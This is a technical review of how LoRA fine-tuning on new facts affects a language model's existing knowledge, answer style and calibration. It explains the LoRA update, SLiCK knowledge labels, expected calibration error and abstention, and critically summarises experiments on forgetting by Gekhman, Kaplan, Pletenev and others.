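# Side effects of LoRA fine-tuning on a language model's knowledge and calibration

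## How LoRA works, and how a model's knowledge and confidence are measured

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a method for training a large language model further without changing its original weights. A developer attaches a small set of new numbers to the model, trains only those, and saves them in a separate file called an adapter. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced the method as a way to fit one large model to many tasks using fewer computing resources. Developers now also use it to teach models new facts, and this use has side effects. The trained model may give wrong answers to questions it used to answer correctly, repeat the same few answers to many questions, stop saying that it does not know, or report a confidence that no longer matches how often it is right.

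There are still practical reasons to put facts into an adapter. A model's knowledge ends with its training data, which for Llama 3.1 means December 2023, according to Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B* model card. The usual alternative to an adapter is to look facts up in an external database when a question is asked. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter* (Pletenev, Marina and colleagues, 2025) points out that this requires a database and slows down each answer. An adapter needs no database, and people publish these small files on model hubs, exchange them, and load them on demand, according to *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026).

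### Weights, fine-tuning and the LoRA update

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that might come next. It represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers, and most of its computation consists of multiplying vectors by weight matrices, which are large tables of numbers. A matrix $W_0$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns turns a vector $x$ of length $k$ into a vector $W_0x$ of length $d$. Pretraining on trillions of tokens sets the values in these matrices, and the model's knowledge, such as facts about Paris, comes from those values.

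Fine-tuning is further training that starts from the pretrained values and uses a much smaller set of examples. Each example has an input $x$, such as a question, and a target $y$, such as its answer. Training adjusts the weights so as to maximize

$$\sum_{(x,y)}\sum_{t}\log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

the log-probability of each token of the target, given the question and the part of the answer that comes before it. Nothing in this formula depends on whether the model could already produce the answer. A familiar fact and an entirely new one enter the sum in the same way.

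In full fine-tuning all of the model's weights may change, and every task leaves behind a new copy of the whole model. LoRA keeps the same objective but restricts the change. It replaces a weight matrix by

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA,$$

where $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns. The number $r$ is the rank, and developers choose it much smaller than $d$ and $k$. The original matrix $W_0$ stays frozen, and training changes only $A$ and $B$. The constant $\alpha$ sets the strength of the update. Dividing it by $r$ reduces the need to search for new settings whenever the rank changes; Hu and colleagues note that, with the common Adam optimizer, changing $\alpha$ does roughly the same thing as changing the learning rate, the size of each training step. At the start $A$ holds random numbers and $B$ holds zeros. The product is then zero, so the adapted model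 begins as an exact functional copy of the original.

For example, suppose a rank-1 adapter has a column $B$ with the entries 1 and 2, and a row $A$ equal to (3, 0, 1). Their product $BA$ is a table with the rows (3, 0, 1) and (6, 0, 2). The table has six entries but is built from only five numbers, and one row is always a multiple of the other. For an input vector $x$, $Ax$ is a single number, a weighted sum of the entries of $x$. Multiplying by $B$ then shifts the output along one fixed direction, in proportion to that number. This is all a rank-1 adapter can do, whereas a rank-16 adapter uses sixteen such sums, each with its own direction.

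Freezing the original weights does not by itself protect old knowledge. The product $BA$ has as many entries as $W_0$, and it changes the output for every input on which $Ax$ is not zero, even if that input is unrelated to the training examples. Freezing does guarantee that any forgetting is reversible, because it occurs only when the adapter is applied. A developer can merge the adapter into the model by computing $W$ once and storing it, so that answers take no longer than before, and can later subtract the update to get $W_0$ back.

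### Counting the parameters of a small adapter

A transformer language model is a stack of layers, each with two main parts. The attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward block, or MLP (multilayer perceptron), transforms the vector at each position separately. Hu and colleagues adapted only attention matrices, whereas Pletenev and colleagues adapted the MLP matrices of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the instruction-following version of Meta's 8-billion-parameter model. The Pletenev experiment, which used 21,036 questions, supplies much of the direct evidence about LoRA and factual knowledge. Its rank was 1 and its $\alpha$ was 2, so $BA$ was multiplied by 2.

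The MLP block in Llama models has three matrices, called gate, up and down (*Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation*, 2026). The gate and up matrices each turn the input vector into a longer one. The block applies a nonlinear function to the gate matrix's result, multiplies it entry by entry with the up matrix's result, and uses the down matrix to return the vector to its original length. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the 8B model has 32 layers, and its vectors have 4,096 entries before widening and 14,336 after.

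An adapter on a matrix with $d_{in}$ inputs and $d_{out}$ outputs has $r(d_{in} + d_{out})$ parameters. At rank 1 this comes to

$$1 \times (4{,}096 + 14{,}336) = 18{,}432$$

for the gate matrix and likewise for the up matrix. The down matrix has the two dimensions the other way round, which leaves the sum unchanged. Three matrices make 55,296 parameters per layer, and 32 layers make 1,769,472, or about 0.02% of the model's 8 billion. Each of the frozen matrices, by comparison, holds 58,720,256 weights, over three thousand times as many as its adapter. The count grows in proportion to the rank, so the same adapter at rank 16 would have about 28 million parameters. How many facts fit into a given number of parameters is a separate matter, taken up later.

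### Testing a fact: P_correct and the SLiCK labels

To tell whether fine-tuning damaged a model's knowledge, researchers need to know what the model knew beforehand. They can't read this off the weights, so they ask the model questions. They write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Toledo District, capital, Punta Gorda), and use a template to turn it into a question with a short answer, such as "What is the capital of Toledo District?" The model must answer from its weights, without consulting any documents.

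Asking a model a question once is a poor test of what it knows, because its answer varies with the wording around the question. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method to address this, SLiCK (Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge). It uses few-shot prompts, which show the model some solved examples before the real question. The examples show what form the answer should take, which matters with a base model that has not been trained to follow instructions. Each SLiCK prompt contains four examples of the same relation the question asks about. For instance, one prompt gives the occupations of a film director, an actor, a philosopher and a politician before asking for the occupation of the geneticist Ron Konopka.

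For every fact the method uses ten such prompts with different random examples, and collects two kinds of answer. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at each step and so yields one answer per prompt. Temperature sampling draws tokens at random according to their probabilities, with a setting, the temperature $T$, that controls how much chance the less probable tokens get. SLiCK draws 16 answers per prompt at $T = 0.5$. That makes 10 greedy and 160 sampled answers, 170 for a single fact. For a question $q$ with correct answer $a$ and a model $M$, the quantity

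$$P_{correct}(q, a; M, T)$$

is the fraction of answers that are correct, calculated once for the greedy answers ($T = 0$) and once for the sampled ones ($T > 0$). Four labels follow from the two fractions.

| Label | Greedy answers | Sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | all correct | no condition |
| MaybeKnown | some correct, but not all | no condition |
| WeaklyKnown | none correct | at least one correct |
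| Unknown | none correct | none correct |

The Toledo District question shows how the labels are assigned. The district is in Belize, and Gekhman and colleagues report that the greedy answers from their model, Google's PaLM 2-S, include both Punta Gorda, which is correct, and Belmopan, the national capital. Suppose four of the ten prompts produce Punta Gorda and six produce Belmopan. Then $P_{correct}$ at $T = 0$ is 0.4, which is strictly between 0 and 1, so the fact is MaybeKnown regardless of the sampled answers. If all ten greedy answers had been wrong but 3 of the 160 samples had been Punta Gorda, the fact would have been WeaklyKnown. The same fact may get a different label for another model.

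SLiCK counts an answer as correct only if it matches the reference exactly, so a paraphrase counts as an error and can make the question's label wrong. When Gekhman and colleagues examined 100 answers that had failed to match, 90 were wrong, 6 were paraphrases, and 4 were correct but more or less detailed than the reference. Some questions are also ambiguous. "Where is Benedict located?" has the reference answer Hubbard County and the label Unknown, but several American places are named Benedict, so an answer that names a state could refer to a different Benedict or just be less precise.

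The cut-offs at exactly 0 and exactly 1 also make a fact's label sensitive to the choice of prompts. If a model gets a fact right under 95% of all possible prompts, and the ten prompts are independent draws, the chance of ten correct answers is $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%. If any answer is wrong, the fact is only MaybeKnown. A new set of prompts could therefore change the label without any training. Comparisons before and after fine-tuning are more reliable if they use the same prompts both times.

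Pletenev and colleagues use a simpler version with three labels. They also use ten prompts with four examples each, but take the examples from TriviaQA, a collection of general trivia questions, instead of from the same relation. A fact is HighlyKnown if the model is right under all ten prompts, MaybeKnown if it is right under only some, and Unknown if it is never right. Since this scheme has no round of 160 sampled answers, many facts that would be WeaklyKnown under SLiCK presumably end up as Unknown. However, the scoring is more lenient, since a response counts as correct if the reference answer or one of its listed aliases appears anywhere in it. The Unknown categories in the two studies are therefore not quite the same.

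### New facts, shifts and forgetting

In what follows, a new fact is a question and answer that was Unknown to the model before fine-tuning. If training succeeds, its label improves. Pletenev and colleagues call any improvement, such as a move from Unknown to MaybeKnown, a positive shift, and any worsening a negative shift. They use these terms for facts both in the training data and outside it. In the example above, if none of the ten answers contained Punta Gorda after fine-tuning, that would be a negative shift from MaybeKnown to Unknown.

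Forgetting means that, after fine-tuning, the model wrongly answers a question it answered correctly before. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, define "hallucination" this way, though elsewhere the word covers many kinds of false statements. To measure forgetting, they keep a group of HighlyKnown facts out of the training data, called the held-out known facts, and track the model's accuracy on them during training. The training data contain other HighlyKnown facts and Unknown ones. Accuracy on the HighlyKnown training facts measures how well the model has learned the question-and-answer format, and accuracy on the Unknown facts measures how many new facts it has learned.

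A fact can make a negative shift without being forgotten in this sense. If the model goes from ten correct answers to nine, the fact is no longer HighlyKnown, but the model will usually still answer a single test question correctly. Gekhman and colleagues mention that a tuned model that answers wrongly may have lost the fact, or may still encode it but fail to produce it. Their measurements, like most others of this type, do not distinguish between these cases.

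### Calibration and expected calibration error

A model can be wrong often and still be useful, provided its confidence shows when to distrust it. Confidence here means a number between 0 and 1 attached to an answer. It is calibrated if it agrees with the frequency of correct answers: of 100 answers given with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write perfect calibration as

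$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1.}$$

No finite test can check this for every value of $p$. The common remedy is to sort the answers into groups, or bins, of similar confidence and compare averages within each bin. The expected calibration error (ECE), which Guo and colleagues credit to earlier work by Naeini and others, is

$$ECE = \sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|acc(B_m) - conf(B_m)\bigr|.$$

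Here $n$ is the number of answers, $M$ is the number of bins, and $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in bin $m$. In each bin, $acc$ is the share of correct answers and $conf$ is the average confidence. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, and we divide the confidence scale into three bins of equal width.

| Bin | Answers | Average confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
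| 0 to 0.33 | 20 | 0.30 | 8 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 0.33 to 0.67 | 30 | 0.60 | 15 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 0.67 to 1 | 50 | 0.90 | 35 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.15. Overall, the model is right 58% of the time with an average confidence of 0.69, a difference of 0.11. The ECE is larger because the model is underconfident in the lowest bin, and taking absolute values keeps that error from cancelling out the overconfidence elsewhere.

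A model can have a low ECE even if it is inaccurate and its confidence scores are uninformative. For example, a model that is right on 20% of questions and always reports a confidence of 0.2 has an ECE of zero, but its scores don't help a user tell right answers from wrong ones. Many studies therefore also report the AUROC, which Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, define as the probability that a correct answer receives higher confidence than a wrong one. A value of 0.5 means that the scores separate the two no better than chance.

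### Where the confidence number comes from

Both measures require a confidence score, and there are several ways to get one from a language model. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) sorts 27 methods into three families: token probability, agreement among sampled answers, and confidence the model states in words.

Token probability comes directly from the model's output distribution. An answer usually has several tokens, and Kim and Kang combine their probabilities with the geometric mean, so an answer of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 scores the square root of 0.36, or 0.6. Multiplying the probabilities without taking the root would give 0.36 and would penalize long answers for their length. The same answer can also score differently after a bare question than after a prompt that asks for an answer and a confidence, so figures from different studies are comparable only to the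 extent that their prompts are similar.

Agreement requires no access to probabilities. We ask the model the same question many times and count how often its answers match. Unlike $P_{correct}$, agreement compares the answers with each other rather than with the true answer. In the Toledo District example, six of the ten answers were Belmopan, so agreement gives a confidence of 0.6 in a wrong answer, while $P_{correct}$ is 0.4. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) likewise cautions that consistency does not guarantee correctness.

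Stated, or verbalized, confidence is part of the text that the model writes. A model prompted for its best guess and the probability that the guess is correct might reply "Belmopan" and "0.8". The model generates that 0.8 as a string of tokens, and it need not equal the probability of the token "Belmopan" or how often the model gives that answer across repeated samples. Fine-tuning could worsen a model's calibration by one of these scores and not by another, so any claim about calibration has to specify the score used.

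### Abstention

A model may abstain, meaning it declines to answer for lack of knowledge, instead of giving an answer with low confidence. *AbstentionBench* (2025) instructs its automatic grader to count replies such as "I don't know" or "I am not sure" as abstention, along with replies that point out a fault in the question, but not direct answers without sufficient caveats. Abstention differs from refusing a harmful request. A model that declines to explain how to build a weapon may have the information but withhold it because of what the user might do. *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) treats the two as separate behaviours and looks for a separate direction in the model's internal activity for each.

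Terminology varies between papers. Pletenev and colleagues count "refused" answers, but the phrases they list, such as "I couldn't find any information", are abstentions as this report uses the term. Their scoring treats an abstention as a failure because it does not contain the correct answer, so a fact on which the model always abstains is labeled Unknown, just like a fact it always gets wrong. If the model abstains less after training and guesses correctly, the label improves even though the training may have taught it nothing about that fact.

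When a model is allowed to abstain, a single accuracy figure is ambiguous. If it answers 60 of 100 questions and gets 36 right, its accuracy is 60% on the questions it answered and 36% on all of them. A more cautious model could raise the first figure while lowering the second. For models trained to say "I don't know", Gekhman and colleagues therefore report both the share of questions answered and the accuracy on those questions.

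## What happens to facts the model already knew

Before 2024, several researchers conjectured that fine-tuning a language model on facts it does not know would teach it to make facts up. Gekhman and colleagues tested this in the study that introduced the SLiCK labels, and much of the later work follows their design. They used full fine-tuning on the base version of PaLM 2-S, so their results apply to LoRA only by analogy. Later LoRA experiments show the same kind of losses, though with weaker controls.

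### The original experiment

The questions came from EntityQuestions, a collection built from the Wikidata database. Gekhman and colleagues chose 12 relations, such as a person's place of birth or a musician's record label, and assembled training sets of 6,142 questions each that differed only in their share of Unknown facts. They also removed every training question that shared a subject or object with a test question. Training therefore could not supply test answers, and a lower test score meant that the model was doing worse on facts it had known before.

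Each model trained for up to 50 epochs (passes through the training data), by which point it answered every training question correctly. Accuracy on a separate development set peaked after 5 to 10 epochs, which the group recorded as the early-stopping point. By then the model had learned most of the Known examples but only a small fraction of the Unknown ones. As it learned the rest, its accuracy on other questions declined.

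This decline could mean that new facts do harm, or only that they take the place of more useful training examples. To find out, the group deleted the Unknown examples from each set and retrained on the rest. The Unknown facts did little harm until the model learned them. Deleting them made almost no difference at the early-stopping point, but after 50 epochs the models trained on the full sets were clearly worse than those trained on the reduced sets, and the gap grew in proportion to the share of Unknown facts.

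A linear regression over all training sets and epochs puts a size on the effect:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{kn}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{unk}}{|D|}.$$

Accuracy is in percent, $|D|$ is the size of the training set, and $N_{kn}$ and $N_{unk}$ are the numbers of Known and Unknown training examples that the model currently answers correctly. The formula accounts for 86% of the variation in accuracy. If half of the training set is Unknown, learning all of that half should lower accuracy by $8.3 \times 0.5 = 4.15$ percentage points. In the run with such a set, accuracy fell by 4.2 points, from 43.0% at early stopping to 38.8% after 50 epochs. On seven relations that never appeared in training, the coefficients were smaller, at +3.2 and −3.0, but had the same signs, so learning where unfamiliar places are can make a model worse at naming the founder of a company.

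These overall figures understate the damage to known facts, because a third of the test questions were Unknown and the model got nearly all of those wrong anyway. The group also trained models on a single category of fact and broke down the test results by label. The figures below are percentages of correct answers. The "natural" set has the same mixture as EntityQuestions, with about 36% Unknown facts.

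| Training set | HighlyKnown, early stop | HighlyKnown, 50 epochs | MaybeKnown, early stop | MaybeKnown, 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown only | 98.7 | 98.4 | 60.1 | 58.8 |
| MaybeKnown only | 98.4 | 97.5 | 69.9 | 68.2 |
| Natural mixture | 98.0 | 95.5 | 67.6 | 61.7 |
| Unknown only | 95.6 | 55.8 | 52.9 | 36.6 |

A model trained to the end on only new facts got 44% of the HighlyKnown test questions wrong. With the natural mixture, accuracy fell by just 2.5 points on HighlyKnown questions and by 5.9 points on MaybeKnown questions, which test facts the model knew less securely.

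Training on MaybeKnown facts, which the model recalls unreliably, gave the highest overall accuracy (43.6%, against 40.5% for the HighlyKnown facts it knew best). Nearly all of the advantage came from MaybeKnown test questions. Training on unreliably recalled facts seems to make the model better at recalling others like them. For a developer who only wants to teach a task, this suggests choosing familiar but imperfectly known examples and stopping early. Early stopping is little help to someone who wants to add facts, because the model has not yet learned most of them by then.

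### Replications, and a direct comparison with LoRA

Kaplan and colleagues repeated the experiment on open models, with 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts from four relations. Under full fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-1.5B reached 93% accuracy on held-out known facts in the first epoch or two, while it was learning the question format, then fell to 78.0% as it learned the Unknown facts. When they left the Unknown facts out of the training set, accuracy stayed at about 96%. Both runs taught the model to give the same kind of short answer, so the format cannot explain the difference. Two larger models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, ended 11 to 12 points lower when trained with the Unknown facts than without them.

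Accuracy fell more on facts that the models knew less well. On MaybeKnown facts, it fell by about 21 points in the 1.5B model and by 18 to 19 points in the larger two. Even when training included no new facts, the 1.5B model's accuracy on WeaklyKnown facts dropped from roughly 16% to below 5%. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that training on well-known facts may make barely accessible ones harder to recall.

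The same study also trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with LoRA on the same data, which makes it the most direct comparison of LoRA and full fine-tuning. With adapters on all modules, the model learned about 95% of the new facts, as it did with full fine-tuning. Accuracy on held-out known facts ended at 81.4% with rank 16 and 83.4% with rank 64. LoRA therefore prevented between three and six points of the fifteen-point drop that full fine-tuning caused.

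Models trained with adapters also learn new facts slowly. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, trained a rank-64 adapter on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to match 800 medical terms with their codes in a standard catalogue of symptoms. Before training, they sampled 50 answers for each term. The model took an average of 2.9 epochs to learn a code if at least one sample had been right, and 11.4 if none had.

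How new facts are distributed across topics may matter more than their overall share. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) invented people with a birth year, death year, field of study and university, and first trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on some of them so that those facts became known. They then applied full fine-tuning to questions about all four attributes. When every example for one attribute was new, accuracy on known facts about that attribute fell by more than half, and accuracy on real-world questions also fell. Even a small number of new facts did severe damage when the training set contained no known examples of the attribute. If some known examples remained, the decline was gradual until new facts dominated. Tests with EntityQuestions showed the same pattern. A developer who adds a modest file of facts of a kind the model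 has never seen, such as product codes, could therefore damage its existing knowledge more than the low overall share of new facts would suggest.

### Adding facts with a rank-1 adapter

Pletenev and colleagues asked how many new facts a LoRA adapter can learn before it harms the model's other knowledge. They generated 21,036 questions from DBpedia, a database of facts taken from Wikipedia, and deliberately included both popular and obscure subjects. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 2,732 of these facts were HighlyKnown, 3,931 MaybeKnown and 14,373 Unknown.

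The group drew 1, 10, 50, 100, 500 or 3,000 of the Unknown questions at random and trained a rank-1 adapter for the MLP layers on each set. Training lasted ten epochs, with batches of 16 examples and a learning rate of 0.001. Each training example was a question followed by its short answer, with no solved examples before it. After training, the group relabelled all the facts, including the trained ones. Other runs added known facts or paraphrases to the training data, but the following results come from the runs without them, in which the adapters learned at least 98% of the target facts.

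| New facts | Positive shift | Negative shift | Facts that fell from HighlyKnown to Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.034 | 0.053 | 5 |
| 10 | 0.021 | 0.245 | 409 |
| 50 | 0.060 | 0.148 | 392 |
| 100 | 0.067 | 0.172 | 314 |
| 500 | 0.096 | 0.195 | not reported |
| 3,000 | 0.222 | 0.235 | not reported |

The negative shift exceeds the positive shift in every row and is largest with only ten new facts. The last column shows shares of the 2,732 HighlyKnown facts. With ten new facts, 15% of these HighlyKnown facts went from always right to never right.

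Ten facts fit into a single batch, so that run would have made only about ten updates to the weights, each computed from the same ten examples. The run with one fact made as many updates and did far less damage, so the number of updates can't be the whole explanation. Part of the peak comes from a few answers that the tuned model kept repeating. They account for 29% of the complete losses at ten facts but only 7% at 50, and without them the count would be lower at ten facts (about 290) than at 50 (about 365). The choice of facts may also have affected the result, since another ten questions might have produced a different figure, and Pletenev and colleagues give no error margins for the shifts.

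### What the shifts are shares of

The paper does not define the denominator of the positive and negative shifts. Both could be shares of all 21,036 questions. Alternatively, the negative shift could be a share of the 6,663 MaybeKnown or HighlyKnown questions, which could get worse, and the positive shift a share of the 18,304 Unknown or MaybeKnown questions, which could improve.

The choice of denominator changes the balance of gains and losses. At 3,000 new facts, if the shares are of all questions, there would be about 4,940 losses and 4,670 gains, and most of the gains would be the trained facts themselves. With the narrower denominators, there would be about 1,570 losses and 4,060 gains. At ten new facts, losses far outnumber gains with either choice.

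The paper's absolute counts suggest that the negative shift is a share of all questions, not just of the 6,663 facts that could become less reliable. In one run trained on 500 new facts plus some known ones, the negative shift was 0.213, and 1,134 facts fell from HighlyKnown to Unknown. If 0.213 were a share of the 6,663 facts, there would be 1,419 declines in total, and only 285 of them would be smaller ones. That would be surprisingly few, given that 3,931 facts started as MaybeKnown and needed to fall just one step. As a share of all questions, 0.213 leaves room for more than 3,300 smaller declines. If this reading is right, the shift of 0.245 at ten new facts means that about 5,150 answers became less reliable, or 77% of those that could.

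### Where the gains and losses occur

Pletenev and colleagues checked what the facts that moved all the way between Unknown and HighlyKnown had in common with the training data. They call a change a domain shift if the question involves the same type of subject or object as a trained question. The types come from DBpedia. For example, 24 of the 390 relations in the test set apply to populated places. They call a change target-based if the tuned model's answer is one of the answers it was trained on, and a change can be both target-based and a domain shift.

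In one of the paper's examples of a gain, the model was asked which region batata vada, an Indian snack, belongs to. It answered "India" before training and "Maharashtra" afterwards. In an example of a loss, it was asked which Swiss canton Gachnang lies in, and its answer changed from the correct "Thurgovia" to "Aargau". This loss would be target-based if Aargau was the answer to a training question, and a domain shift if the training set contained any question about a populated place. The paper does not assign reasons to its individual examples.

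| New facts | Complete gains: same domain | Complete gains: trained answer | Complete losses: same domain | Complete losses: trained answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 24% | 27% | 4% |
| 50 | 57% | 40% | 45% | 15% |
| 100 | 69% | 36% | 51% | 11% |

The table is weak evidence for the group's conclusion that training on a domain helps other facts in that domain more than it hurts them. The 390 relations fall into 92 domain categories, so a hundred randomly chosen facts will cover many of them, and a large share of any changes would count as domain shifts by coincidence. A fair test would compare the table's percentages with the share of unchanged facts in the same domains, which the paper does not report. The gains may also include the trained facts, since the test set contains them. With 100 new facts there were 185 complete gains, so perhaps only 85 concerned facts outside the training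 set. Complete losses outnumbered complete gains at every number of new facts for which the paper gives both counts. Roughly half of the losses at 10, 50 and 100 facts fit none of the group's explanations.

Some of these changes may not be changes in knowledge. Batata vada does come from India, so "Maharashtra" is a more specific answer, which the model may have known before fine-tuning. The paper counts a similar change as a loss. When asked where the cinematographer Amir Mokri was born, the model switched from "Iran" to "Tehran". A response only has to contain the reference answer, so "Tehran, Iran" would have matched "Iran", but "Tehran" alone does not. A model that has learned to give shorter answers can therefore lose points for facts it still knows.

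### General benchmarks and the habit of short answers

Pletenev and colleagues used two main benchmarks to look for damage beyond their own questions. MMLU has multiple-choice questions on many academic and professional subjects. TruthfulQA has questions that people often answer with a popular misconception. In its MC1 version, the model chooses the one true answer from four or five options, so guessing would score between 0.20 and 0.25. The group also had the model write its own answers to TruthfulQA and scored them with BLEU and ROUGE, which measure how many words and phrases they share with reference answers.

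| New facts | MMLU | TruthfulQA MC1 | BLEU | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.677 | 0.382 | 35.8 | 60.3 |
| 1 | 0.682 | 0.359 | 33.7 | 57.4 |
| 10 | 0.615 | 0.305 | 12.5 | 22.8 |
| 50 | 0.660 | 0.306 | 18.9 | 34.5 |
| 100 | 0.663 | 0.304 | 17.0 | 34.9 |
| 500 | 0.649 | 0.290 | 10.1 | 26.0 |
| 3,000 | 0.579 | 0.294 | 11.4 | 27.8 |

The MMLU score dipped with ten new facts, nearly recovered, and then fell by almost ten points at 3,000. TruthfulQA MC1 dropped to about 0.30 with ten facts and stayed there. When the number of new facts rose from one to ten, accuracy on ARC, a set of school science questions, fell from 79.7% to 72.5% on the easy part and from 55.2% to 52.1% on the hard part. The paper gives no ARC score for the original model, so the total loss is unknown. Scores on LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning, hardly changed.

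BLEU and ROUGE fall much further than the other scores. At ten facts, BLEU loses 65% of its original value, compared with 20% for MC1 and 9% for MMLU. This is probably due to a change in answer style. The training answers were names such as "Turin", while the reference answers in TruthfulQA are mostly full sentences. If a model has learned to answer in a word or two, its answers will share few words with the references even when they are correct. One run with many paraphrases supports this explanation. Its BLEU score was fairly high at 29.4, but its MMLU score was the lowest of all at 0.441, so the two scores appear to measure different kinds of damage.

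Style is a less convincing explanation for the multiple-choice results, where the model does not have to compose an answer. Something other than answer length must account for most of the ten-point loss on MMLU, although the benchmark tests both reasoning and knowledge, and the score does not show which declined. It is harder to tell how many of the 409 complete losses at ten facts were due to style. All test prompts, before and after training, included examples with short answers, which should have reduced the difference in style, but answers like "Tehran" show that some difference remained.

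Unlike Kaplan and colleagues, Pletenev and colleagues did not include a run trained only on known facts, which would have separated the effect of new knowledge from the effects of the format and of training in general. In their closest run, which used one new fact and ten known ones, 153 facts fell from HighlyKnown to Unknown, compared with 5 when the model was trained on the new fact alone. Since the data contained only one new fact, most of that damage probably came from the training itself.

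### Other models and gentler training

Pletenev and colleagues ran a smaller set of experiments on Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3. As with Llama, the TruthfulQA score dropped sharply between one and ten new facts and recovered slightly at 100, so the poor result at ten is less likely to be specific to one model. They report shifts for only four Mistral runs, each with one new fact plus one or ten paraphrases or known facts. In all four, the positive shift (0.159 to 0.196) exceeded the negative shift (0.106 to 0.146), the reverse of the usual Llama result. One new fact cannot have taught Mistral the answers to thousands of other questions, so most of the positive shift must reflect a change in how the model answers. This is a reason to interpret the Llama shifts carefully too.

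The largest uncertainty is how much damage milder training would have avoided. Pletenev and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.001, 20 times the one Kaplan and colleagues used, and trained every run for ten epochs with no early stopping. They mention trying other learning rates and ranks but report detailed results for only one setting.

Milder training does not remove the problem entirely. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi used a learning rate of 0.00001, a hundredth of the rate in the rank-1 experiment, on the same Llama model. In a second test, they trained it on 400 terms from the Gene Ontology, a standard vocabulary for the functions of genes, and left out another 400. The original model knew the codes for 22 of the trained terms and 21 of the others. It was more likely to lose a code it had known if the term was not in the training data. These numbers are small, and the study counted a code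 as lost if the model got it wrong after any of the 20 epochs, even if it later recovered. Only 5.8% of the untrained terms that the model had originally got wrong ever became correct.

Fine-tuning can also weaken broader abilities, though not always the same ones. In *Learning New Facts with QLoRA*, Zheng, Warichet and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen3-4B facts about places in 14 small cities, with invented codes in place of the real names. QLoRA is a form of LoRA that stores the frozen weights at lower precision to save memory. On average over five benchmarks and five repetitions, the model kept about 98% of its original score with a rank-8 adapter, but less than 40% with a rank-64 adapter. Scores for coding, instruction-following, general knowledge and reasoning all declined, but TruthfulQA scores stayed fairly stable, whereas they fell steeply in the Llama experiment.

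Zheng and colleagues also trained adapters on 94,000 mathematics examples. At rank 32, the average benchmark score fell by only 1.6 points, from about 73. Adapters of the same rank trained on the map facts lost between 17% and 27% of the original score at the checkpoints the group compared. The comparison is loose because the mathematics runs used different settings and a single epoch, but it fits the earlier finding that training on new facts does more harm than training on tasks the model can already do.

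## Why learning new facts disturbs old ones

There are three main explanations for why learning new facts damages old ones. The first is that a model has limited room for facts, so new facts displace old ones. The second is that fine-tuning rewards an answer to every question, including questions the model could not have answered before, so the model may learn to produce plausible answers without drawing on what it knows. The third is interference, in which the model stores similar facts in overlapping ways, so an update meant for one of them changes the others.

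All three explanations could be true at once, but they lead to different predictions. If the cause is storage, the damage should be widespread and grow with the number of new facts, whatever those facts are about. If the cause is a copied habit, the damage should be similar whenever the training data contain facts the model does not know. If the cause is interference, the damage should mainly affect old facts that resemble the new ones.

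Kaplan and colleagues tested these predictions with full fine-tuning. In their experiment with 8,000 known and 8,000 new facts, accuracy on held-out known facts fell by about 15 points. This drop does not show which explanation is right, because the new facts were at once numerous, unknown to the model and similar to the old ones. The researchers therefore invented facts whose number and similarity they could vary separately.

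### Invented places and random identifiers

Each invented fact assigned a made-up place to a real country chosen at random. In some runs, Kaplan and colleagues named the places by recombining the tokens of real place names, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena. In other runs, they used random identifiers such as Loc_fcfb46ee. They kept the wording of the questions and the training settings the same, and trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on between a thousand and a million of these facts. In every run, the model learned all the invented facts and still answered at least 90% of the known training questions correctly.

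The invented names lowered held-out accuracy by several points even in the smaller runs, and by 39 points at a million facts. The identifiers lowered it by 0 to 4 points at every size. The form of the new answers made almost no difference. When the group replaced the real countries with invented country names or random labels, training on a million facts still lowered accuracy by 38 to 41 points with name-like places and by about 4 with identifiers.

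This is strong evidence that this model did not run out of storage. A million facts about identifiers should need at least as much room as a million facts about invented names, yet learning them did little damage. Storage can still be the limit elsewhere. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and Qiu (2026) pretrained small transformers on English and Spanish text, then fine-tuned them on Spanish. Models already close to saturation could not learn new information without overwriting what they had learned before.

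The result is also hard to explain as a copied habit, since both kinds of data trained the model to name a country for an unfamiliar place. But the identifiers look nothing like real place names, so a model could learn to answer questions about them without changing how it answers questions about real cities. A name like "Bergadena" offers no such cue. The experiment is therefore evidence against a habit that applies to all questions, but not against one that depends on the kind of name in the question.

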